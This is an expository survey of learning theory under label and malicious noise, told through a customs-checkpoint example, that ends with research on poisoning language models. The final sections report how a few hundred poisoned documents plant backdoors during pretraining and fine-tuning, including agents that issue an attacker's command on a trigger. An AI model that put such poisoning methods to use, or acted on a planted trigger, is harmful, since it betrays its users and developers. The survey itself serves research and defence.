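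Records of innocent travellers remove the difficulty under random noise. At the checkpoint with 101 attributes, about 999 in 1,000 records from the other oracle would show the same kind of innocent traveller. The official would know at once to let that kind through, even if almost half of the labels were wrong.

They help against malicious errors too. Suppose that the rule depends only on how many attributes a traveller has. Kearns and Li give one algorithm that uses only smugglers and another that uses both groups:

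- With smugglers only, the official arrests travellers with a given number of attributes if they make up at least a share ε/4n of the records. This tolerates errors at a rate of ε/8n.
- With both groups, the official compares the counts for each number of attributes and chooses the label with more records. This tolerates a rate of ε/8.

For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, these rates are 0.0125 per cent and 1.25 per cent. In the smuggler files, a false record only has to pass a very low threshold, but when both groups are included, it is weighed against honest records of the same kind.

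### Pulling an average

So far, each false record has counted once, however unusual the traveller it describes. Some algorithms give more weight to instances with extreme measurements, which lets an adversary outweigh many unaltered instances with a few extreme ones.

Suppose the official takes n measurements of each traveller, such as age and luggage weight, and scales them so that each follows a standard normal distribution independently of the others. The true rule is a halfspace, meaning the official should arrest a traveller if a certain weighted sum of the measurements is positive. To learn this rule, the official has to find the direction of its weights. For this calculation, labels are +1 for smugglers and −1 for everyone else.

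*Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) describes a simple method that uses the average of y·x over the records as the direction, where x is the list of measurements and y is the label. If no records are corrupted, measurements unrelated to smuggling cancel out. The average then points in the true direction and has length √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is the average absolute value of a standard normal measurement.

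Random flips reverse a share η of the terms, so the average becomes

(1 − 2η) × 0.80 in the true direction.

The arrow is shorter but has not turned, so the official still finds the right rule with enough data.

If an adversary replaces a share η of the records and always uses the same false example, the average is

(1 − η) × 0.80 in the true direction, plus ηz,

where z is the false instance multiplied by its label. The adversary can choose any z. At η = 0.01, the honest part has a length of 0.79, so a z of length 79 in the opposite direction cancels it completely. A slightly longer z reverses the rule, and the official arrests every innocent traveller and lets every smuggler through.

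Whether a z of this length looks suspicious depends on the number of measurements, n, because the typical length of an honest x is √n. With 100 measurements, that is about 10, and the probability that an honest traveller's x has length 79 or more is below 10^(−1,000). An honest x that long is impossible for practical purposes, although no point has zero density under a normal distribution.

With 10,000 measurements, nearly all honest travellers have a length between 98 and 102. A traveller of length 79 would be conspicuously short, but the adversary can bring it into that range by adding random measurements, of length about 61, at right angles to the direction of the intended pull. Over many records these additions cancel out, as the irrelevant measurements of honest travellers do, but the pull of 79 remains.

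The next table shows the largest error an adversary can cause with 1 per cent of the records if every false instance has the typical length.

| Measurements | Typical length | Pull of the false records | Largest error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.32 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |

The error is the angle between the true direction and the learned one, divided by 180 degrees. In the last row, the pull is larger than the honest part, which is 0.79, so the adversary can reverse the rule.

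Some of these attacks don't need false labels. The adversary can invent smugglers whose measurements put them just on the smugglers' side of the dividing line but very far along it. With 100 measurements and η = 0.01, correctly labelled smugglers at a distance of 1,000 shift the average by 10 at almost a right angle to the true direction. This turns the average by about 85 degrees and gives an error of about 47 per cent. These records would not mislead a learner that looks for a rule consistent with the data, because they never contradict the true rule. Averaging is vulnerable because it also uses the size of the measurements.

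### Filtering by a known distribution

An official who knows which kinds of traveller can pass the checkpoint can delete every record of a kind that can't, without losing any honest data. In the example with four kinds of traveller, if c₁ is true and the official deletes the records of w, only c₁ of the two rules fits the remaining data. In the example with 10^29 kinds, an official who could reliably check whether a given kind ever passes could remove every false record.

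The adversary can respond by giving wrong labels to travellers who do pass. It does this in the single-oracle proof, so the filter deletes nothing and the limit is still ε/(1 + ε).

An official who also knows the frequencies can work out how many records of the disputed kind are false, but not which ones. Half of those records are labeled "smuggler" and half "innocent", and either half could be false.

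Filtering has a similar gap in the averaging example. Klivans and colleagues consider instances spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. A learner can ignore any example that is not on the sphere, so they assume the adversary uses only points on it. Even so, averaging tolerates malicious noise only at a rate of order ε/√n. For ε = 0.1 and 10,000 measurements, the calculation behind the table above gives a limit of about 0.25 per cent.

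A filter that doesn't know the centre of the data can compare the points with each other. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) calls this naive pruning. The filter calculates the distance between every pair of points and removes a point if more than a small share of the others are far from it, where "far" means somewhat more than the typical distance of order √n. With high probability, this removes no honest points, and every remaining point is within roughly that distance of the true centre.

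The false points that remain after filtering can still combine to cause a large error. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) examines estimating the average of normally distributed data after removing every point longer than 2√n, where n is the number of measurements in each point. With a share η of false points and plenty of data, the error is still of order η√n, whereas the best possible error is of order η. For 10,000 measurements per point and 1 per cent false points, these errors are about 1 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

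*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains why testing points one at a time cannot close this gap. False points at a typical distance in random directions may be impossible to distinguish from genuine ones, but their effects largely cancel out. They do serious harm only if their effects align, which the learner can detect only by examining many points together, as outlier-removal algorithms do.

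Most officials do not know D, and they cannot safely estimate it from the corrupted records. However, Blanc's algorithm for nasty noise under a known distribution doesn't need a full description of D. An uncorrupted sample of on the order of d/ε⁴ unlabeled instances, up to logarithmic factors, is enough, where ε is again the excess error.

At the checkpoint, a camera that filmed everyone who passed could supply this sample, as long as the adversary could not tamper with the film. The sample would not help the official exceed the limit for malicious noise, because the proof of that limit holds even if the official knows D.

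## What efficient algorithms can tolerate

With unlimited computing time, an official can tolerate malicious errors at any rate below ε/(1 + ε) by checking every rule against the records. That search is infeasible for conjunctions of a thousand attributes. Efficient algorithms, which run in polynomial time, often tolerate only a much lower rate. The rate they tolerate depends on the class of rules and on what the official may assume about D.

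### Hoping for a clean batch

Kearns and Li give a general method that turns any efficient learner for honest data into one that tolerates some malicious errors. Let s be the number of honest examples with which the original learner reaches an error below ε/8 at least half of the time. The method then works like this:

1. Draw s fresh records and run the original learner on them.
2. Repeat this many times and keep every hypothesis.
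3. Draw some more records and output the hypothesis that contradicts the fewest of them.

A batch of s records is free of errors with probability (1 − η)^s. At η = ln(s)/s this is about 1/s, so the official can expect a clean batch after about s attempts, which is a polynomial number.

For s = 1,000, the rate ln(s)/s is about 0.7 per cent. At that rate, a batch contains seven errors on average, but about one batch in 1,000 contains none. The learner succeeds on half of the clean batches, so about one run in 2,000 gives a good hypothesis. With 8,400 runs, which use 8.4 million records, the official has a 98 per cent chance of getting at least one good hypothesis.

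An official who used only one batch of 1,000 records would need an error rate well below 0.1 per cent. Repetition can raise the tolerable rate by a factor of about ln(s), but not much more. At an error rate of 5 per cent, only one batch in about 2 × 10^22 would be clean.

The records in step 3 contain errors too, so the original learner has to be run with a target error of ε/8. If η is at most ε/8, a hypothesis with error below ε/8 contradicts at most ε/4 of the test records on average. A hypothesis with error ε or more contradicts at least 3ε/4 of them on average, so a large enough test can distinguish the two.

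For conjunctions of twenty attributes and ε = 0.1, the formula for error-free data gives s ≈ 1,160, and the method tolerates an error rate of about 0.6 per cent. With a thousand attributes, s is about 55,500 and the tolerated rate falls to 0.02 per cent, although the limit with unlimited computing time is still 9.1 per cent. For a class of VC dimension d, the method's best rate is of order (ε/d) · ln(d/ε).

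Step 3 is harder under nasty noise because the adversary sees all the records before it acts. The hypotheses and the test records may depend on each other, so an ordinary test can mislead the official. Blanc and colleagues found a more careful way to combine the runs. Their equivalence theorem for arbitrary distributions also extends the rate of order ln(s)/s to nasty noise.

### An efficient algorithm that reaches order ε

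Some classes have much better algorithms. For example, for rules that depend only on how many attributes a traveller has, Kearns and Li's majority vote tolerates an error rate of ε/8, which is within a constant factor of the limit.

The proof uses the fact that all honest records with the same number of attributes have the same label, so any record in such a group with the other label is an error. The official chooses each group's majority label, so the resulting rule contradicts at most as many records in the group as there are errors in it. Over the whole sample, the rule contradicts no more records than the adversary corrupted, which is enough to guarantee a good hypothesis.

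With 100 attributes, the official makes 101 comparisons instead of searching through 2^101 rules. The algorithm needs at most a constant factor more examples than learning from error-free data would require. The same argument works for any class that divides the instances into a small number of groups and gives each group a single label.

### Conjunctions and the set-cover problem

For conjunctions, the official has to choose conditions that rule out the innocent travellers while contradicting few smuggler records. Suppose that there are three kinds of innocent traveller, A, B and C, and that each smuggler record fails at most one of these conditions:

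| Condition | Innocent travellers it rules out | Smuggler records it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous | A, B | 1.0% |
| One-way ticket | B, C | 1.0% |
| Heavy luggage | A, B, C | 1.8% |

The best conjunction is "heavy luggage", which contradicts 1.8 per cent of the smuggler records. At each step, a greedy method chooses the condition that contradicts the fewest smuggler records per innocent kind newly ruled out. It starts with "nervous", at 0.5 per cent per kind, and then needs "one-way ticket" to rule out C, for a total of 2.0 per cent.

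This is a weighted set-cover problem, where the goal is to find the sets with the lowest total weight that together cover a list of items. The problem is NP-hard. The greedy method can choose sets whose total weight exceeds the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items, and Kearns and Li knew of no efficient method with a better guarantee.

They use a version of the greedy method to learn conjunctions with at most k conditions. Honest smugglers satisfy every condition of the true rule, so each of its conditions contradicts at most a share η of the smuggler records, and all of them together at most kη. The greedy method finds a conjunction that costs at most a logarithmic factor more. Its error stays below ε if η is of the order of

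ε / (k · log(k · ln(n)/ε)),

where n is the number of attributes. For a rule with five conditions, it therefore makes little difference whether the official notes a hundred attributes or a million.

Kearns and Li also show that a much better learner would give a better algorithm for set cover. Their proof turns any set-cover problem into records like those in the table. The best conjunction serves as the true rule, and the smuggler records that contradict it serve as the malicious errors.

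Suppose that there are twenty equally common kinds of innocent traveller, that the best conjunction ruling out all of them contradicts 1 per cent of the smuggler records, and that an efficient learner tolerates 1 per cent errors at ε = 0.05. The learner's conjunction must also rule out all twenty kinds, because misclassifying even one would give an error of 5 per cent. It contradicts less than 5 per cent of the honest smuggler records, plus at most the 1 per cent that are false, so the total is less than about six times the minimum.

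An efficient learner that outputs conjunctions and tolerates an error rate of ε/r gives an efficient algorithm that solves set cover to within a factor of 2r. If the learner tolerated a rate close to ε, that algorithm would beat the greedy method, which Kearns and Li say would be a significant breakthrough. This is evidence that efficient learners cannot reach the limit for conjunctions if they must output a conjunction, but learners that may output other kinds of rule could do better.

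### Halfspaces under an unknown distribution

Most later research on efficient learning with malicious noise concerns halfspaces (also called linear separators), such as the rule in the averaging example. A halfspace's boundary is the set of points where its weighted sum of the n measurements is zero.

When the data has no errors, linear programming finds a good halfspace in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm known since the 1990s handles random label noise for every distribution and every noise rate below one half.

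For malicious noise and an unknown distribution, the clean-batch method tolerates a noise rate of about ε/n. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) report in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* that nobody made significant progress on this bound for many years. Researchers began to improve on it when they made assumptions about the distribution.

For examples spread evenly over a sphere, Kalai and colleagues raised the rate of malicious noise that the averaging method tolerates from order ε/√n to roughly ε/n^(1/4) by deleting pairs of examples that are too close together. In high dimensions, two uncorrupted examples are almost always far apart, so the deletion stops the adversary from sending the same false example repeatedly.

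### Removing outliers

Klivans, Long and Servedio improve the averaging method by looking for false records that pull in the same direction. Their algorithm for the uniform distribution has four steps:

1. Find the direction in which the records have the largest mean square. (Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, does this efficiently.)
2. If this mean square is not suspiciously large, go to step 4.
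3. Delete every record that lies far out in that direction, and return to step 1.
4. Average the remaining records as before.

In the earlier example with 10,000 measurements, the 1 per cent of records that were false had typical lengths but all extended 79 units in the same direction. Honest records have a mean square of 1 in every direction, but the false ones raise the overall mean square in that direction to about 63. The official can delete every record that extends more than 10 units in that direction and lose practically no honest ones.

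The adversary can avoid this by pulling less hard. If the filter allows a mean square of up to 2 and 1 per cent of the records are false, the false records can pull by only about 10 units each. That shifts the average by 0.1 and causes an error of at most about 4 per cent. This holds for any number of measurements.

More generally, the false records can shift the average by an amount of order √η, so an error below ε requires η to be of order ε². The actual threshold in the algorithm also includes a logarithm, and the rate it tolerates is of order

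ε²/log(n/ε).

The filter deletes few honest records. With m records, each round deletes at most about 6n·log(m) honest records and at least 4m·log(m)/n false ones, so nearly all the deleted records are false if m is much larger than n².

The method also extends to isotropic log-concave distributions. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, which gives it a single peak and thin tails. Examples include the normal distribution and uniform distributions over convex shapes. "Isotropic" means that the measurements are uncorrelated and each has mean zero and variance one.

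Honest outliers are still rare because the tails are thin, so the filter works. But the average may point in a somewhat wrong direction even when all the data is honest, and the resulting rule may be only slightly better than guessing. The algorithm therefore combines many such rules by boosting, which gives more weight to records that earlier rules misjudged. Too much weight on false records would help the adversary, so the algorithm uses a "smooth" form of boosting that limits the weight of each record. The tolerated rate falls to order ε³/log²(n/ε).

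### Concentrating on the boundary

Awasthi and colleagues reach a rate of order ε for all isotropic log-concave distributions. They use a technique called localization, which starts with a rough rule and improves it in about log(1/ε) rounds. In each round, the official does the following:

1. Keep only the records in a narrow band around the current boundary.
2. Give each of these records a weight, with low weights for those that look like outliers.
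3. Among rules close to the current one, choose the one with the lowest weighted hinge loss. This is a penalty for records that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.
4. Make the band narrower for the next round.

The official uses the hinge loss because finding the halfspace with the fewest contradictions is NP-hard, while minimising the hinge loss is easy. Without the weights in step 2, a single false record with very large measurements could outweigh all the genuine ones.

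Outside the band, the rules still under consideration nearly always agree. To reduce the overall error by a constant factor, the official therefore only needs a rule with a moderate error rate inside the band. Suppose the band has shrunk to 1 per cent of honest traffic and η is 0.1 per cent. Even if the adversary puts all its false records in the band, they make up less than a tenth of the records there. For a target error of ε, the last band contains about a fraction ε of the traffic, so the official can tolerate any η below some constant fraction of ε.

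Localization also makes outliers easier to detect. In directions close to the current one, honest records in a band of width b have a mean square of order b² instead of 1, so even a much less extreme false record can be detected. Without localization, the adversary's effect is of order √η and must stay below ε. In the last band, its effect relative to the band's width is of order √(η/ε) and only has to stay below a constant. The algorithm can therefore tolerate a noise rate η larger by a factor of order 1/ε than outlier removal alone can.

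Awasthi and colleagues also calculate what each step contributes. Minimising the hinge loss once over all the records tolerates a rate of about ε²/√n. Narrowing the band raises this to about ε/√n. The outlier weights, combined with an analysis of the variance inside the band, remove the dependence on n.

The next table compares the algorithms for ε = 0.1 when the instances are spread evenly over a ball or sphere. It sets all constant factors to 1, so it shows how the rates change with n but not their actual values.

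| Method | Order of the rate | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | ε/√n | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Averaging without close pairs | ε/(n·log(n/ε))^(1/4) | 2.0% | 0.54% | 0.16% |
| Outlier removal | ε²/log(n/ε) | 0.14% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Localization | ε | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The noise rate that outlier removal can tolerate barely depends on n, but it is lowered by an extra factor of ε. With these figures, it exceeds the rate for deleting close pairs only at around 90 million measurements. Localization avoids both the dependence on n and the extra factor of ε, although its theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

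Log-concave distributions have thin tails, so outliers are rare among the unaltered examples. Their density near the boundary is also neither very high nor very low, so a band of width b there contains a share of order b of the traffic. The checkpoint with only two kinds of traveller has neither property. Even under these assumptions, no algorithm can tolerate a noise rate above order ε, because a variant of Kearns and Li's construction works for the uniform distribution on a sphere.

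### Constant rates with a wide margin

A different assumption is that the data has margin γ, meaning that every uncorrupted instance has length at most one and lies at least a distance γ from the boundary. For any such distribution, an efficient boosting algorithm tolerates a malicious error rate of order εγ·√log(1/γ).

Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, combines a margin with an assumption about the distribution to tolerate a malicious noise rate that does not shrink with ε. The instances are assumed to come from at most 64 equally common log-concave clusters, and the margin must be much wider than the clusters. For ε = 0.1, it must be at least about 48 times the bound on a cluster's standard deviation in any one direction.

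This is consistent with the limit of ε/(1 + ε), which applies when two plausible rules disagree on a share ε of the traffic. With a margin, each cluster lies on one side of the true boundary, so two rules that both satisfy the assumption for the same traffic either agree on all of it or disagree on at least one whole cluster, which makes up at least 1/64 of the traffic. To make two rules that disagree indistinguishable by putting wrong labels on that cluster, the adversary needs a malicious error rate of at least 1/65, however small ε is.

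Shen's algorithm applies the outlier weighting from localization only once, then minimises the weighted hinge loss. If the resulting rule misclassified a genuine record, it would usually also do badly on the many other genuine ones in the same cluster. Together these records influence the loss more than the false ones, whose influence the weights limit.

The theorem shows that a constant rate is possible in principle, but it requires η to be at most 2^(−32), or about one error in 4.3 billion records. For ordinary values of ε, and for any ε above about 2 × 10^(−10), this is lower than the general limit of ε/(1 + ε). Shen made little effort to optimise the constant, but says that this approach cannot bring it close to one half.

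*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends the result to rules that use only a few of the measurements. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the number of relevant measurements but only logarithmically with the total number of measurements.

### Filtering with polynomials

*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) generalises outlier removal to many other classes, whose rules a low-degree polynomial can approximate under a known distribution. The distribution may be normal or otherwise log-concave, or uniform over combinations of yes/no attributes.

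An older method for handling wrong labels finds the low-degree polynomial that best fits the labels and uses its sign as the rule. It fails if the adversary can alter instances, because a polynomial takes very large values far from the centre, and a single false record there can spoil the fit. The new algorithm therefore first looks for polynomials whose average over the records is much larger than the known distribution allows. It deletes the records responsible and repeats the search until it finds no such polynomial. The false records that remain can do only limited harm to the fit.

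Under nasty noise at rate η, the error is at most 2η plus a small excess, which is the best that a deterministic rule can guarantee. A learner with target error ε can therefore tolerate any noise rate below ε/2. For halfspaces and a fixed excess, the running time is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows as the excess shrinks.

The paper also covers "heavy" contamination, in which the adversary may add more records than the honest source provides but cannot delete any. Suppose the official has 1,000 honest records and the adversary adds another 1,000, of which 900 agree with the true rule and 100 contradict it. The true rule then contradicts 5 per cent of all the records. The learner's error is guaranteed to be at most this figure multiplied by the ratio of all records to honest ones, which is 2, plus a small excess. The bound is therefore about 10 per cent, and the 900 correctly labelled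 additions do not raise it.

If all 1,000 additions contradicted the true rule, the bound would be 100 per cent, which is useless. This result agrees with the earlier limits. For malicious noise at rate η, the ratio is about 1/(1 − η) and the true rule contradicts at most a share η of the records, which gives an error of η/(1 − η). The paper also proves that no learner can guarantee an error below half of this bound.

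The next table gives running times for an excess error of 0.1. An intersection of k halfspaces is a rule for arresting a traveller only if k different weighted sums are all positive. Under a monotone rule, a traveller who would be arrested would still be arrested after gaining an attribute.

| Class and distribution | Wrong labels only | Nasty noise | Half of the data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces, normal | n^(O(log k)) | n^(O(log k)) | n^(O(k⁶)) |
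| Monotone rules, uniform | about 2^(O(√n)) | about 2^(O(√n)) | at least 2^(Ω(n)) |

The first two columns are the same, so for these classes, letting the adversary alter instances does not noticeably increase the computing time. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues call this surprising because researchers widely believed that low-degree polynomials helped only against wrong labels. Heavy contamination is harder because it requires a stronger kind of approximation, with one polynomial just above the rule and another just below it, and monotone rules have no such pair of low degree.

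### When only the labels are wrong

If the adversary can change only the labels of randomly selected examples, a learner with unlimited computing time can tolerate any noise rate below one half. For efficient algorithms, this noise is much harder to handle than random label flips.

The correction to averages that works for random noise requires every label to have the same probability of being wrong. Under Massart noise, this probability varies between kinds of traveller, so no single correction works for all the records.

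For decades, nobody had an efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces under Massart noise and an arbitrary distribution. Even with a noise rate of 1 per cent, nobody knew how to reach an error of 49 per cent efficiently. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first such algorithm. If the noise rate is at most η, the rule it learns disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of at most η plus a small excess. The noisy labels disagree with the true rule at a rate of at most η, so the true error is at most about 2η, or about 2 per cent when the noise rate is 1 per cent.

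The algorithm minimises a penalty whose average for each traveller is

(probability of disagreeing with the label − λ) × distance from the boundary,

where λ is slightly above η. The true rule disagrees with the label of any traveller with probability at most η, so its total penalty is negative. The best rule must therefore also have a negative total, which is possible only if it disagrees with fewer than a share λ of the labels in some region far from its boundary. The official uses the rule for that region only, and then repeats the process with the remaining travellers. The result is a list of halfspaces, each responsible for part of the traffic.

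The paper proves that minimising a convex penalty like this once, over all travellers, cannot guarantee a rule even slightly better than guessing. It also suggests that an error much below η may be out of reach for any efficient algorithm.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, confirm this under the cryptographic assumption that no fast algorithm exists for learning with errors, a relative of the noisy parity problem in which the equations use larger numbers and have small random errors. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below a certain constant fraction of η. This limit holds even if only a tiny share of all labels are wrong, which is possible because most examples may have no label noise.

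With unlimited computing time, the official could use those mostly correct labels to reach a much lower error. An efficient learner can do this only if wrong labels are so rare that a batch of order n/ε records is likely to contain none. Efficient algorithms can thus tolerate Massart noise only at a rate of order ε when the distribution is arbitrary. The limit again depends on ε, unlike the limit for unlimited computing time, even though the adversary cannot alter any instances.

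An adversary that also chooses which labels to change makes the problem even harder. With unlimited computing time, the limit on the noise rate a learner can tolerate is ε/2. But for an arbitrary distribution, complexity theorists have strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, even if nearly all labels are correct.

Assumptions about D help here too. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) describes earlier polynomial-time algorithms for Massart noise that can reach any accuracy when the instances are spread evenly over a sphere. Awasthi and colleagues also adapt localization to labels that the adversary chooses freely, and tolerate a noise rate of order ε under isotropic log-concave distributions. They don't need the outlier weights in this case, because the adversary can change only the labels.

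### Rates for halfspaces

The table gives the noise rates at which these algorithms can learn a halfspace with a true error below ε.

| Noise | Assumption about D | Rate tolerated | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | None | Any rate below 1/2 | Polynomial |
| Massart noise | None | About ε/2 | Polynomial |
| Massart noise | Uniform on a sphere | Any constant rate below 1/2 | Polynomial |
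| Freely chosen wrong labels | None | Below ε/2 | Exhaustive search; probably no efficient algorithm |
| Freely chosen wrong labels | Isotropic log-concave | Order ε | Polynomial |
| Malicious noise | None | Below ε/(1 + ε) | Exhaustive search |
| Malicious noise | None | About ε/n | Polynomial |
| Malicious noise | Margin γ | Order εγ·√log(1/γ) | Polynomial |
| Malicious noise | Isotropic log-concave | Order ε | Polynomial |
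| Malicious noise | Wide margin and log-concave clusters | 2^(−32) | Polynomial |
| Nasty noise | Known, such as normal | Below ε/2 | Polynomial for a fixed excess error |

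## What experiments on neural networks show

Nobody can derive exact limits for neural networks like those in the earlier sections, so researchers corrupt the training data and measure what happens. Image classifiers have stayed accurate when most of their training labels were wrong at random, while a few hundred altered documents can plant an unwanted response in a language model. This resembles Kearns and Li's contrast between random and malicious errors, but the theory accounts for only part of the difference. The experiments also measure different harms, since the first kind tests overall accuracy and the second tests whether the model gives the planted response.

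### Random labels on images

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones, trained networks on the mixture and tested them on images with correct labels. They used the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

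| Images | Random labels per correct label | Share of all labels that are wrong | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | over 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | over 70% (correct class among the five best guesses) |

These noise rates can exceed one half because there are more than two classes. If errors are spread evenly over k − 1 wrong classes, each wrong label appears with probability η/(k − 1), and the correct label is still the most common one as long as

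η < (k − 1)/k.

The limit for ten classes is 90 per cent, so the MNIST experiment came very close to it. About 10.9 per cent of each digit's labels were correct, and each of the nine wrong labels made up 9.9 per cent.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested label errors that favoured particular wrong classes, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the correct one. In theory, accuracy should also drop at that point.

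The amount of data the networks needed also roughly follows the theory. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. With two classes and α random labels per correct one, 1 − 2η equals 1/(1 + α), so the sample-size formula for random noise makes the total number of examples grow with (1 + α)² and the number of correct ones with 1 + α. Going from α = 10 to α = 50 should therefore multiply the number of correct labels needed by 4.6, and the measured number rose about five times. The match is only limited evidence for the formula, because MNIST has ten classes and a network is not a minimum-disagreement learner.

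Networks probably tolerate random label noise because they also learn from averages. Each change to the weights during training is an average over a small batch of examples. Random labels pull the weights in different directions and mostly cancel out, while the correct labels all pull the same way. Larger batches made the networks more robust, as expected if this explanation is right.

A further test added images from outside CIFAR-10. Photographs of other kinds of object, given random CIFAR-10 labels, reduced accuracy about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 images did. Images of white noise did not reduce it, however many were added. Such images almost never occur under the true distribution, so they resemble the harmless false records about travellers who never pass the checkpoint.

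### Label errors made by people

Rolnick and colleagues assumed that there was no adversary and that label errors did not depend on the individual image. The second assumption is doubtful for human labels, because people mislabel ambiguous images more often than clear ones. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) adds that simulations in which errors depend on the image often use a randomly chosen pattern, and so may not resemble the mistakes of medical experts.

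The pattern of label errors matters because the overall error rate can be low even when the rate for one kind of image is high. If most of the labels for that kind are wrong, more data from the same annotators won't help.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, built 90 test settings with label errors that depend on the input. They degraded each input, for example by lowering the contrast of a photograph, and had a pool of classifiers label the result. In a low-contrast photograph, a dog's fur and snout become hard to see, and the dog starts to look like a black cat. Two popular methods for training on noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on these errors in ways they did not at comparable noise rates when the errors came from unreliable labellers.

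Classifiers, not people, produced the labels in these tests, though in some of the CIFAR-10 settings the labels matched human uncertainty more closely than those of an earlier synthetic benchmark. The recent work therefore gives no single rate of human error that networks can tolerate, and it is a good reason not to apply the 89 per cent figure from MNIST to human annotators.

### The 250-document experiment

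Experiments with altered examples usually look for a backdoor, a response that a model gives only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The altered examples, called "poisoned", combine an unusual input with a wrong response, so a consistent learner's ability to withstand correctly labelled alterations does not extend to them.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind during pretraining, the main phase in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues instead fixed the number of documents.

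The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

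The planted response was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured it by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable, as gibberish is. An increase of more than 50 over the model's normal output meant noticeable damage. The results were:

- With 100 documents, the backdoor failed.
- With 250 or 500 documents, it worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200.

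The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model, trained on its standard amount of text, and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The result was the same even though the share was about 22 times smaller.

Smaller experiments in the same study had similar results. In one, the team continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned examples to make it switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training when their share was between 0.1 and 5 per cent. In another, the team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the same switch through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised data set. Success rates passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

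The backdoors had little effect on ordinary test scores. A poisoned version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks.

### Objections and limits

flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic’s Security Theater Makes Us All Less Safe* objects that four model sizes in a narrow range and a trivial backdoor cannot establish a universal constant. The objection is right about extrapolation, because the largest model had 13 billion parameters and the study doesn't guarantee that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger one. But the evidence goes beyond the four model sizes. The researchers also varied the amount of data at a fixed model size, and they found the same pattern with a second backdoor response and in fine-tuning.

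In their own summaries, Anthropic restricts the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", while the UK AI Security Institute reports more generally that the required number did not rise with model or dataset size, though it does give the range of sizes. "Near-constant" is more accurate than "constant", because in the fine-tuning experiments the best-fitting formula has the required number growing, extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

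The main gap in this evidence is that the 72 models did not get the training that developers give a model after pretraining so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In a small test on the German backdoor, extra training to answer German questions in English reduced the response to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But that training directly contradicted the planted response, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't count on doing the same.

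### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives ordinary further training. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, with up to 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to be agents that carry out commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

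| Parameters | Success with one type of trigger | Success with another type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. Pretraining benchmark scores were again within one point of the clean models' scores.

Clean training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, but this backdoor needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. With 2,500, the largest model responded to only 1.4 per cent of triggered prompts for the weaker type of trigger, compared with 20 per cent in a matching run at the full poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, or about 500,000 documents. The 1.4 per cent comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as many poisoned documents scored only 0.8 per cent, so figures this low are mostly noise. Because all the models saw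 the same amount of text, the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share made the difference.

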